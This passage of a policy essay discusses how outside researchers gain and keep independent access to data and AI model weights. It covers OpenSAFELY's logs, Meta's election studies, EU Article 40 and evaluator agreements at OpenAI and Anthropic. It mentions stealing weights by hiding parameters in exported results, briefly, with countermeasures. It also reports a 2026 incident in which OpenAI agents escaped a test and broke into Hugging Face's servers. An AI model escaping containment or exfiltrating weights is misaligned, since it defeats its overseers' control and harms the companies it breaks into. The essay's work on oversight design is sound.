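A log can't show which projects deserve access either. At a meeting in June 2026, the profession group supported a study of whether the shingles vaccine prevents dementia. One of the study's two sponsors was GSK, which makes the vaccine. The group was still discussing its rules for commercial applicants at that meeting, according to NHS England's minutes. People will be able to see in the log what the study's researchers run, but they can't use it to decide whether a manufacturer should sponsor research on its own product.

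It is also unclear how many people read the log. By 16 June 2026, the request numbers in OpenSAFELY's *Logs* had reached 26,302, or about 128 for each of the 205 projects on the public list, although some were internal tests. A single request from a University of Bristol project contained 896 jobs. OpenSAFELY's detailed account of the platform gives no figure for how many outsiders look at these records, and no example of one who found misuse. An unread log may still deter misuse and help anyone who already suspects it, but a scheme that relies on scrutiny should pay someone to review its logs.

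Besides relying on the log, the GPs' bodies supported the platform on condition that someone with GP expertise, independent of the authors, would comment on each paper before publication, partly to check that it still matched the approved purpose. Mehrkar (2024) explains in *Clinical Data Publication, Advisory and Support Team (Clinical DATAPAST)* that he had been doing this largely by himself and could no longer keep up. He proposed a team of advisers whose comments would be public, partly to help people who can't read code.

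### The cost of writing code blind

Researchers usually look through individual records to find errors. Dummy data won't reveal, for example, that some practices enter a patient's weight in the wrong units. At a 2023 workshop, participants asked how anyone could judge the quality of messy records without seeing them, and whether this made errors in code harder to fix. RSE TRE Community's *OpenSAFELY community presentation/discussion notes* (2023) give the reply to the second question as "Not harder, slower". The OpenSAFELY team pairs new users with experienced researchers, whom it calls co-pilots, and publishes extensive documentation.

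The Bennett Institute (2025) argues that writing code blind is partly a benefit, because it encourages researchers to start with a hypothesis and discourages them from changing the analysis midway. This is only half convincing, because a researcher still sees her aggregated results after each run and can keep changing the code until she gets a result she likes. The dummy data protect patients' privacy, while the public history of her code would reveal the repeated attempts.

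### A public log for model weights

A similar service for model weights could use a small open-weight model in place of dummy data. A researcher would write her code on the small model, then submit it to run on the private one through the same interface. The small model would be better for practice than dummy data because it is a real model, so she could find out whether her method detects anything. But the two models would have different internal parts, so she couldn't ablate the same ones in both. Her code would have to find the relevant parts itself, for example by training a probe on each layer and keeping the probe that worked best on new inputs.

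Each log entry would record the researcher, the project, the model version, the operations, the computing time and whether the job succeeded. It should also record how long the job waited to start, because a developer could obstruct a critical study by leaving it in the queue. Someone other than the developer should keep the log.

OpenSAFELY can publish all its code because researchers write it without seeing patients' data. But code for a study of model weights could itself be dangerous. The fine-tuning team's files, for example, might include the training examples that were best at removing a model's safeguards. For jobs like this, the log entry should still appear immediately, but with only a general description of the method.

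The entry should also include a hash of the files. A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different one. When the scheme later released the code, anyone could recalculate the hash and confirm that these were the files that ran. The panel would set a release date, perhaps in 12 months or when the developer had fixed the weakness, and would have to publish a reason for any extension. Some files, such as training examples on virology, might never be safe to release, and an independent specialist should read those on the public's behalf.

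Someone could also steal the weights by submitting code that hides parameters in what looks like a table of results. Human checkers probably wouldn't notice, so the service should round the figures and limit the size of exports. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which would take almost 550 years to copy at one megabyte a day. A thief might still find a small part of the model useful, so checkers should also question any export that the study doesn't need.

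### Which studies could run this way

Submitting code works well when a researcher can specify every step in advance. The deception team, for example, could run its main experiment as one job, with 4,000 scenarios on the original model and 50 ablated versions. Submitting code is less suitable when each result determines what to try next.

| Type of work | Suitable for submitted code? | When the team would need to explore interactively |
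|---|---|---|
| Testing dangerous abilities with a fixed set of questions | Yes | If the answers are hard to interpret |
| Checking a developer's published claim | Yes | If the result differs and the team wants to know why |
| Training probes on prepared scenarios | Yes | While choosing the scenarios |
| Ablating a long list of components | Yes | If one of them has a surprising effect |
| Measuring refusals after fine-tuning | Yes, with fixed training examples | If the training fails for no obvious reason |
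| Working out what an unfamiliar component does | Only for the final confirmation | For most of the work |
| Looking for weaknesses through conversation | Only if software writes the messages | When a human tester adapts to each reply |

Interactive work should be easier to allow on a model than on patient records. OpenSAFELY hides individual records because they contain private information. The deception team would write its own scenarios, so it could read the model's answers and activations one at a time without invading anyone's privacy. The service mainly needs to protect the parameters, and it can do this by restricting what leaves the environment.

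The team could therefore explore the model in a live session while the service recorded every command. The team would then submit code to confirm its findings on the scenarios it had set aside. The log would show straight away that a session had taken place, but the commands could stay private until the team published its results or 12 months had passed. Most of the commands would be dead ends, and researchers might be reluctant to follow a hunch if their rivals could watch.

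## When the company under study chooses the researchers

A public log covers only the researchers who were granted access. NHS England has little to lose if one of them finds that a blood thinner harms the kidneys. A statistics office also has little to lose from most studies of wages or schooling, although a government department may dislike a finding about its own policy. But a company that lets outsiders study its product could lose customers or face new regulation because of what they find.

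*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) argues that the problem is unusually bad in technology because the companies that might face regulation also control the data on what their products do. A company can have good reasons to refuse access, such as its users' privacy, but it may give the same reasons when it fears the results, and outsiders will have trouble telling the difference. Social media companies have handled researchers' requests for longer than AI developers have, and their record shows several ways that company control over access can go wrong.

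### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

In 2020 researchers at New York University built a browser extension to study political advertising on Facebook. It copied the ads its users saw there and Facebook's explanations of why they were seeing those ads.

*Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy* (Clark, 2021), by a product director at Facebook, gives the company's side. Before the researchers launched the extension, the company warned them that it would break the terms of service. In October 2020 it gave them 45 days to stop, a deadline that fell after the presidential election, and in August 2021 it disabled their accounts. Clark objected that the extension evaded Facebook's detection systems and collected data about people who had never installed it. He added that the researchers had turned down a fuller dataset on how advertisers chose their audiences.

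Edelson and McCoy replied in *We research misinformation on Facebook, it just disabled our accounts* that they collected identifying information only about advertisers and that Facebook was using privacy as a pretext.

Clark had also linked the decision to an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator. In *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*, Levine (2021), who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, told Mark Zuckerberg that the order had not required Facebook to act. The company had already acknowledged this. Levine added that Facebook could have made an exception for good-faith research.

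The letter refutes one of Facebook's justifications but not the others, and it doesn't establish the company's motive. Even if Facebook cared only about privacy, its dataset was not a full substitute for the extension. The researchers wanted to see how Facebook labelled ads, and nobody can use Facebook's own list of political ads to find the ones it failed to recognise as political.

### The dataset that left out half the users

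Researchers who accept a company's data also depend on the company to prepare it properly. Social Science One, a consortium through which Facebook shared data with academics, offered a huge table of publicly posted links, with counts of how often users viewed and clicked each one. Researchers waited almost two years for the data, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues.

In September 2021 Facebook admitted that the American figures excluded everyone whose political leaning it couldn't detect, about half its US users. Fabio Giglietto, an Italian academic, had first noticed the problem. ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* (2021) reports that other researchers had by then spent about two years on the data.

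The error had made Facebook look worse, at least in one study. When Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated their analysis with the corrected figures in *Addendum to: Research note*, the share of clicks that went to fake news fell from 10% to 7%, though their main finding still held. The lower figure is some evidence that Facebook did not drop the users to protect its reputation, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues also see no sign of intent. Bak-Coleman and colleagues go too far in saying that researchers could not check the table against any other data, since Allen and colleagues compared it with figures from the audience research firm Nielsen. But nobody caught the error in time to keep it out of published papers.

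A developer could make a similar mistake by giving a researcher a different version of a model than its customers use. To guard against this, it could publish a hash of the weights before the study starts and let an independent engineer confirm that the research environment and the public service both load those weights. If customers get a compressed version, the researcher should be able to study that one too.

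### The 2020 election studies

Meta, Facebook's parent company, began a much closer collaboration in 2020 to measure how Facebook and Instagram affected political attitudes during the US presidential election. Two academics, Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, led the outside team and chose 15 more researchers. The team designed the studies with Meta's researchers.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the experiments, which involved 23,377 Facebook users who had agreed to take part. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Facebook showed some of them less content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Such content made up 36.2% of what they saw, compared with 53.7% for the control group. The change had no measurable effect on eight sets of attitudes that the team had specified in advance,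 including polarisation and belief in false claims. The experiment was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. In other experiments, people left the platform for a time, saw feeds without reshared posts, or saw the newest posts first.

The academics had strong protections on paper. They took no money from Meta and registered their analysis plans before they had any data. The lead academic authors had the final say on the analysis plan and controlled the text. Meta could not block any result.

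The project also had an independent observer, or rapporteur, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He sat in on 350 online meetings and carried out 41 interviews. In *Science* in 2023, he called the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but described the arrangement as "independence by permission" and said future collaborations should not copy it. He explained why in an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

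Meta paid for the research and kept the raw data on individual users. The academics could check code and watch Meta's staff run it, but they couldn't analyse the data on their own computers, as they normally would. Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds. It also didn't let the academics invent new features to test, so they could study only changes that Facebook already knew how to make. The team came from people already connected with Social Science One, whom Meta had arguably vetted.

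In Wagner's most telling example, the academics working on one paper asked Meta for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta refused. After the journal had accepted the paper, one of the academics mentioned that the data would have been useful, and a Meta researcher replied that Meta could have provided some. Another team on the project was already using a different kind of network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta's staff had withheld information or the two sides had misunderstood each other. Former Meta employees told him that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything.

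Meta also influenced the order of the papers. Its researchers recommended finishing the experiments first, and had told Wagner that these were probably the least likely to find large effects. The first headlines were favourable to Facebook. However, experiments are also quicker to analyse and easier to publish in leading journals, and the academics agreed to the order.

Meta released a statement with the first papers, *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*. In it, Clegg (2023), then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout" and that Meta had no authority to restrict their findings. He is correct about the findings, and Wagner agrees that the academics controlled the papers' conclusions. But Clegg doesn't address Meta's power over the questions and the data, which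 is what Wagner meant by permission.

### What Meta changed during the experiment

A further problem came to light after publication. One of the papers had compared Facebook's usual feed, which an algorithm ranks, with a chronological one, and found that the proportion of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed. But the paper didn't report that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to the ranked feed during the experiment to limit false claims of voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% around that time.

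As a rough calculation, suppose the untrustworthy share was 100 in the chronological feed and 59.1 in the ranked feed. If the emergency changes had cut the ranked figure by 24% throughout the study, it would have been about 78 without them (59.1 ÷ 0.76). The ranked feed's untrustworthy share would then have been 22% lower than the chronological feed's, instead of 41% lower. The real correction could be smaller, because the drop began only on 3 November, or larger, because a surge of election rumours may have hidden part of the effect. Bagchi and colleagues also measured untrustworthy content differently from the original paper.

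Meta told the editor of Science that it had been forthcoming about the changes. Wagner said that Facebook had announced them publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely, according to Courthouse News. Bagchi and colleagues argue that a platform could change its algorithm to improve a study's results, since it doesn't have to register such changes the way the academics registered their plans. They don't claim that Meta was trying to do this, and Meta had an obvious reason for the changes that was unrelated to the study.

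Fixing the model version, as the deception team's scope does, would remove most of this risk. The developer should also have to report changes to anything around the model that could affect the results, such as its system prompt or the filters on its answers.

Research that needs a company's permission can end when the company stops giving it. Bagchi and colleagues could make their estimate only because Facebook had shared the Social Science One data, which it has not updated since 2022. Meta did not repeat the partnership for the 2024 election, and had made its platforms harder for academics to study, according to Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures*.

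### Choosing researchers who are likely to agree

A company can influence a field without interfering in any study. Suppose ten competent researchers would each study a product's harms in a different way, and three of them use methods that tend to find little harm. If the company helps only those three, they will publish more and rise faster, even though each reports her findings honestly. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this industrial selection. In their example from medicine, the makers of a group of heart drugs funded only researchers whose methods tended to make the drugs look safe and effective.

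*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, a 2026 preprint by Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, examined 295 papers from Science, Nature, PNAS and related journals for ties to industry. In 49% of the papers, at least one author had recently worked for, collaborated with or received funding from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. Only 20% of the papers disclosed any tie to industry. The tenth of authors with the most support had 79% of the total, counting each year of support from each company as one unit.

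These figures are less damning than they look. A paper with a dozen authors is counted even if only one of them has a tie to any of the four companies. And since only 21% of authors had any tie, the top tenth of authors would have received roughly half the support even if the companies had divided it equally among those with ties.

The pattern of topics is more suggestive. Industry ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and rare in research on platform dynamics. This could be because companies prefer to help researchers who study users' mistakes, or because experiments on sharing need more help from a company. The preprint acknowledges that it can't prove that companies redirected anyone's attention, which would require knowing whom they turned away.

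### How Article 40 takes the choice away from the platform

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a regulator decides which researchers get access to a platform's internal data. Article 40 covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher applies through an online portal to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the Act. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides whether to approve her. For Meta, that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. If the coordinator approves her, it sends the platform a formal request, which the platform has to answer.

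Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains the conditions in Article 40(8). Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the work. They must be able to keep the data secure, and must commit to publishing their results free of charge. The data they ask for must be necessary and proportionate to their purpose. That purpose must be to study systemic risks in the EU, such as disinformation or the spread of illegal content, or measures to reduce those risks.

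The platform has 15 days to ask the coordinator to amend the request, and it must propose another way to meet it. The only grounds are that the platform doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It can't object that a study is hostile or uninteresting. The coordinator then has 15 days to decide.

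The second ground is broad, and a platform could try to describe almost anything about its algorithm as a trade secret. But the duty to offer an alternative makes it harder for the platform to simply refuse access. The same procedure would suit an AI developer's security concerns. A developer that objected to a request to read activations would have to say which outputs were dangerous and suggest an alternative, such as a smaller export or a session on its premises.

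The detailed rules for internal data took effect on 29 October 2025, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Delegated act on data access enters into force* (2025). The European Commission's early enforcement concerned a different part of Article 40, which lets researchers ask platforms directly for data that is already public. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made these requests too burdensome. That December it fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Act, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. Platforms that obstruct researchers therefore risk a fine, but we can't tell from these cases how quickly or fairly coordinators vet applications for internal data.

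Article 40 also denies internal data to researchers who have no research organisation behind them, however good their records. *The European Commission has adopted a delegated act on access to data* (2025), from the Polish regulator UKE, summarises the independence condition as having "no commercial ties". If the condition were applied that strictly to AI, it would have the same drawback as a ban on commercial applicants.

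### Testing AI models without permission

Article 40 does not give anyone a general right to inspect an AI model's weights. Researchers who test a model through its public interface don't need the developer to approve their project, but they need an account and have to accept the developer's terms. A rule against bypassing a model's safeguards also covers researchers who are testing whether those safeguards work.

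The artist Reid Southen reported in January 2024 that Midjourney had banned him from its image generator after he showed that it could produce near copies of frames from well-known films. He opened two more accounts to continue, and the company banned those too. The bans show how easily a company can interrupt this kind of research. They don't prove on their own that Midjourney was punishing criticism, because a commercial service may close accounts that break its rules.

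In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (March 2024), Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two voluntary promises. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from being sued for good-faith work in the public interest, provided they followed established practice for disclosing security flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from closure. At the time, Meta and Anthropic decided for themselves what counted as good faith, and Longpre and colleagues wanted that decision taken out of the companies' "sole discretion".

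They were right to insist on this, since a company that can withdraw its protection from anyone it considers unhelpful has promised very little. The proposal would let people test a public model without fear of losing their accounts, but it would not give them activations or weights. It could also attract people who want to misuse a model and call it research, so someone outside the company would have to check their conduct quickly.

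The idea had support at an October 2024 workshop run by Stanford, MIT, Princeton and the non-profit Humane Intelligence, where many speakers wanted legal and technical protection for outside evaluators. At the same event, OpenAI's Lama Ahmad described three kinds of outside evaluation, according to Freedom to Tinker, a Princeton technology policy blog. OpenAI recruits people to attack its models, works with specialist assessors, and supports independent research on evaluation. In all three, OpenAI chooses who takes part or receives support.

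Anthropic had done something similar that August, offering invited researchers up to $15,000 for finding ways round the safeguards on a system it had not yet released. Programmes like this can find serious flaws, and they give participants clear permission to look for them. But the company picks both the people and the target, so these programmes don't protect an uninvited researcher who wants to test something else.

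### Claims that companies suppressed research

Some of the best-known complaints come from companies' own staff. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, lost her job in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that Google fired her for refusing to retract it. Google said she had resigned, and its head of AI, Jeff Dean, said that the paper ignored relevant research and that its authors had submitted it for internal review too late. The paper was published a few months later, so the case is better evidence of the pressure an employee can face than of a company keeping findings from the public.

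In a later complaint, four members of Meta's staff gave the US Congress internal documents to support their claim that the company had hidden research on risks to children from its virtual reality products. They said that Meta had deleted or edited evidence of harm, and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data. Meta answered that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy. Bak-Coleman and colleagues treat cases like these as evidence that technology companies "routinely" find harm and conceal it, but a handful of leaks can show only that something happened, not how often.

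### What would count as proof

These cases involve three different problems, though people often describe them all as censorship. In suppression, a company stops or alters a particular study because it dislikes the likely result. In a chilling effect, researchers avoid a subject or soften a paper because they fear what the company might do. In selection, the company shows gatekeeper bias when it chooses researchers.

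| Problem | Evidence that would establish it | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | The original draft or data, the order to stop or change it, and signs that the stated reason was false | A closed account, or a contract that allows the company to block a report |
| Chilling effect | Records of abandoned studies, or a fall in critical work among researchers who depend on the company but not among others | Researchers saying that they feel nervous |
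| Selection | A full list of applicants, including those refused, with their topics and the quality of their plans | Many successful applicants having ties to the company |

By this standard, nobody has fully established suppression in the Ad Observatory case. Facebook certainly disrupted the research, but its motive is in dispute. The election studies raise a strong suspicion of selection, because Meta had already dealt with the researchers who took part. However, Wagner noted that some of them were longstanding critics of the company.

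The evidence for a chilling effect consists mainly of threats. X told some researchers to delete their data or pay $42,000 a month, and sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, over a report that hate speech had increased on the platform. Some researchers probably changed their plans as a result, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues don't say how many studies were dropped. An anonymous survey of researchers could record which projects they had abandoned and why, and compare those who rely on a company's data with those who don't.

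Selection would be the easiest of the three to test if developers published their refusals. Without that record, an outside body could send a developer pairs of invented applications that differed only in whether the study would test one of the developer's safety claims. Suppose the developer accepted 50% of the applications that would not test a claim and 30% of those that would. The test would need about 93 applications of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. A public record of real applications would be more practical, because no developer gives outsiders access to its weights on that scale, and its staff would soon notice so many applications from strangers.

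Suppression is the hardest to detect from outside, because outsiders may not know that an unpublished finding exists. In response to a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, OpenAI stated that evaluators may publish freely on models it has released. For results from testing before release, they need its approval or are bound by a confidentiality agreement. This doesn't prove that OpenAI has ever suppressed a finding, but if it had, the evaluator might not be free to tell anyone.

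## Reviewing results before publication

A company can control what outsiders say about it through a confidentiality agreement or through prepublication review, in which the body that holds a protected resource reads a report before it is published. How much the review restricts a researcher depends on what that body is allowed to do after reading the report.

### Five powers over a report

Suppose the deception team finds that the model lies more often than its developer has claimed. The contract could give the developer any of five powers over the team's report.

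The weakest form of review is advance sight, where the developer gets the report a few days early and can prepare an answer or start fixing the problem, but can't ask for changes. A right to comment lets the developer point out mistakes and dispute the interpretation, but the team decides what to change.

A right to redact lets the developer remove material. A well-drafted contract limits this to categories listed in advance, such as details of the model's architecture. The team keeps its conclusions but may lose some of the evidence for them.

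With a right of approval, the team can't publish until the developer agrees to the text, so the developer can hold out for a softer summary. The strongest power is a veto, which lets the developer stop the report whatever changes the team offers. A right of approval can amount to a veto if the contract sets no deadline and doesn't limit the reasons for refusing, because the developer can then block a report by never answering.

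Even the weaker powers, to read results before publication and comment on them, are useful to a company. Reading the results early gives it time to publish a favourable study of its own first, and researchers will find it hard to ignore comments from a company that decides whether they get access again.

### What data services check

Data services mostly avoid these powers. ONS staff check our economist's tables for disclosure risks and relevance to her project, but not whether her conclusions are right or a minister will like them. If she finds that a scholarship did nothing for poor students, staff apply the same rules to releasing her figures as they would if it had worked.

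These checks can still weaken a paper. Suppose only four students in one town received the scholarship and all four dropped out. Staff would withhold that figure because neighbours might recognise the students, and the economist would have to combine results from several towns. But staff would also have withheld the figure if all four had graduated. A useful test of any redaction is whether the holder would have removed the same detail from a favourable report.

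OpenSAFELY's GP adviser also has a right to comment on each paper. The papers often describe care that GPs provide, so he could have a professional interest in the findings, but he can't stop a paper by disagreeing with it.

In a scheme for model weights, the developer would have little reason to control what the deception team concluded from its files once they had passed an output check.

### Publication limits in drug trials

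Drug companies have often claimed much more power over the academics who run their trials. Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2006), in *Constraints on Publication Rights in Industry-Initiated Clinical Trials*, read the protocols of 44 company-initiated trials that ethics committees in Copenhagen and Frederiksberg had approved in 1994 and 1995. Forty of the protocols (91%) limited the right to publish. Twenty-two (50%) gave the company ownership of the data, the right to approve the manuscript, or both. None of the papers from these trials mentioned the limits.

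In *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016) examined a larger and slightly later sample of 647 protocols, which six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of these, 456 mentioned an agreement on publication, and 393 of those (86%) let the industry partner review or disapprove manuscripts. Another 39 (9%) placed no constraint on publication, and the other 24 referred to separate documents that the researchers could not see.

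The 86% may overstate companies' control over publication, because it counts companies that could only comment together with those that could block publication. Neither study shows how often companies used these powers. Of the 432 trials whose terms Kasenda and colleagues could read, 164 (38%) had not led to a published paper, but trials go unpublished for many reasons, including too few patients or little interest in a dull result.

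The evidence on secrecy is clearer. Papers from 197 of the 268 published trials (74%) did not report the agreement. In 25 cases the authors' statements suggested that they had not been restricted, but 18 of the 25 protocols recorded a restriction. Readers of those 18 papers would have had no reason to wonder what the company had asked the authors to change.

### AI evaluations before the embedded programmes

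In October 2025 METR published a review of OpenAI's safety tests on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. Before releasing the model, OpenAI had fine-tuned it on biology and cyberattacks to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. METR examined the method and made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported that it had adopted nine. METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement that required it to submit the review for OpenAI's approval.

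METR discloses this in the first lines of the post and explains in a footnote what changed. It kept its conclusions but made one material edit. At OpenAI's request, it removed a mention of differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft, because the company considers such drafts confidential.

The edit was small, but it affected one of METR's main criticisms. METR had asked for clear criteria for when a model's abilities reach the "High" level in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI answered that it had internal thresholds for biology and chemistry but did not share them. METR could publish this complaint, but not how the earlier draft had differed. The difference may have been trivial, and readers at least know where something was left out, which they could not tell from the Danish trial papers.

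A month later, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside assessments as a way to validate safety claims and guard against blind spots. A right to approve publication undermines the first aim, because a good result is less convincing if OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing a bad one.

Anthropic wrote reports on the risks of its own models, and METR assessed their arguments using internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff. In a 2025 review, METR tried to indicate wherever its conclusions relied on non-public evidence. When it reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work, METR (2026) received an unredacted copy and promised to update its review if changes to the public version materially affected its opinions. Without such a promise, a company could get a favourable review and then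 change the report before publishing it.

Anthropic's involvement did not prevent criticism. METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's separate general risk report of February 2026, on the risks of AI systems doing AI research, and wrote that it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". It objected, among other things, to the size and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on. This is good evidence that METR could publish an unfavourable verdict, although it doesn't show whether METR softened other verdicts.

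METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, is a broader study of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine the risk that agents used inside the companies might act against their developers' intentions. According to a redaction statement near the top of the report, none of the companies removed anything important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

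The companies could also drop out without publicity, which probably made it easier to recruit them for a pilot. But as a result, readers can't tell whether the four named companies were the only ones that started. The redaction statement could still be accurate if a fifth had withdrawn because it disliked what METR was finding. A company that stayed could also have gained influence over the text by threatening to leave.

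METR next investigated a real incident. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, examine its records. According to Reuters, the two groups had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps.

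OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report, which came out in August. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented on it, but they said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

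OpenAI could therefore influence the report without a veto. Even a right to comment gave it some power, because the evaluators had their own reasons to keep developers willing to cooperate. A statement about redactions wouldn't cover anything an evaluator had decided not to write.

### The October negotiations

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators working inside AI companies should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". A few days later OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence". Two unnamed people told Reuters that both companies were privately asking for strict control over publication as late as 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

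The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to competitors. One idea under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators work. Another was to bar an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That ban would limit leaks, but it would also make the evaluator more dependent on the one company it could serve.

Anthropic replied that Reuters' description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, while new ones would need its approval at first. OpenAI said it would redact confidential information but was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions, it said.

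These answers contradict the report less than they seem to, because a company can give up approval of the whole text and still control much of it by defining "confidential" broadly. Reuters also saw an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. By then, more than 200 researchers had signed a public letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

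### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

During the same weeks, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Their dispute with the company is partly about what employees may tell an evaluator.

Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He said that "talking to METR was my job" and that he believed OpenAI had really fired him for raising safety concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's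 intellectual property.

OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm.

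Outsiders can't settle this from the public evidence. OpenAI has not said what each researcher disclosed, and the researchers are describing private conversations. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone may break a confidentiality rule while doing work the company asked for, especially if the rule is unclear.

In an open letter, the researchers warned that OpenAI's handling of their dismissals was making former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included continuing to work with outside evaluators. The warning is plausible whoever is right about the dismissals, because an employee who doesn't know which conversation got a colleague fired may avoid all of them. If fewer employees were willing to talk to evaluators, or if they said less, that would be evidence of an actual chilling effect.

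A weights scheme could reduce this fear by giving employees a written list of what they may not tell an accredited evaluator. Anything else they said in good faith inside the secure environment would not count as a leak. The company could still protect its secrets, because the evaluator would already be bound by confidentiality and the company could ask for redactions before publication.

### Anthropic's tiers and OpenAI's agreements

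On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced three tiers of access for evaluators. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the main terms. OpenAI signed its agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In the table, a checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training, and a dash marks a term that press reports of the announcement do not specify.

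| Agreement | Scope | Access | Contact with staff | Redaction | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | A narrow investigation, here the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Limited | – | Part of the approval process | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Anthropic, second tier | – | More information than the first tier | – | Yes, but the evaluator may dispute it publicly | No approval needed |
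| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Risks, incidents and company practices | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Staff may treat METR like a colleague, outside the excluded categories | Narrow categories set in advance, which METR may dispute publicly | No veto |
| OpenAI and METR | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run, with a second assessment under discussion | Checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour and monitoring records | No interviews listed | Confidential information | None announced |
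| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice (four months) | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Pre-approved staff, or others once OpenAI is involved | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Staff statements need attestation or independent proof |
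| OpenAI and Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests (six weeks) | Selected models, tests, results and safety documents | Pre-approved researchers | Confidential information | No public results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Analysing models' internals during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers | Confidential information | None announced |

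METR has the most freedom in Anthropic's third tier. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company as saying that METR may state whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic also generally tries to share otherwise excluded details about architecture, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. In return, the METR team has to keep its work from METR colleagues, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

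Anthropic's first tier is weaker than it needs to be. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. That justifies redacting SecureBio's review, but not having the power to withhold all of it. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review, so SecureBio has a reason to make a good impression. A fair rule would give more access and freedom to evaluators who handle secrets carefully, whatever they find.

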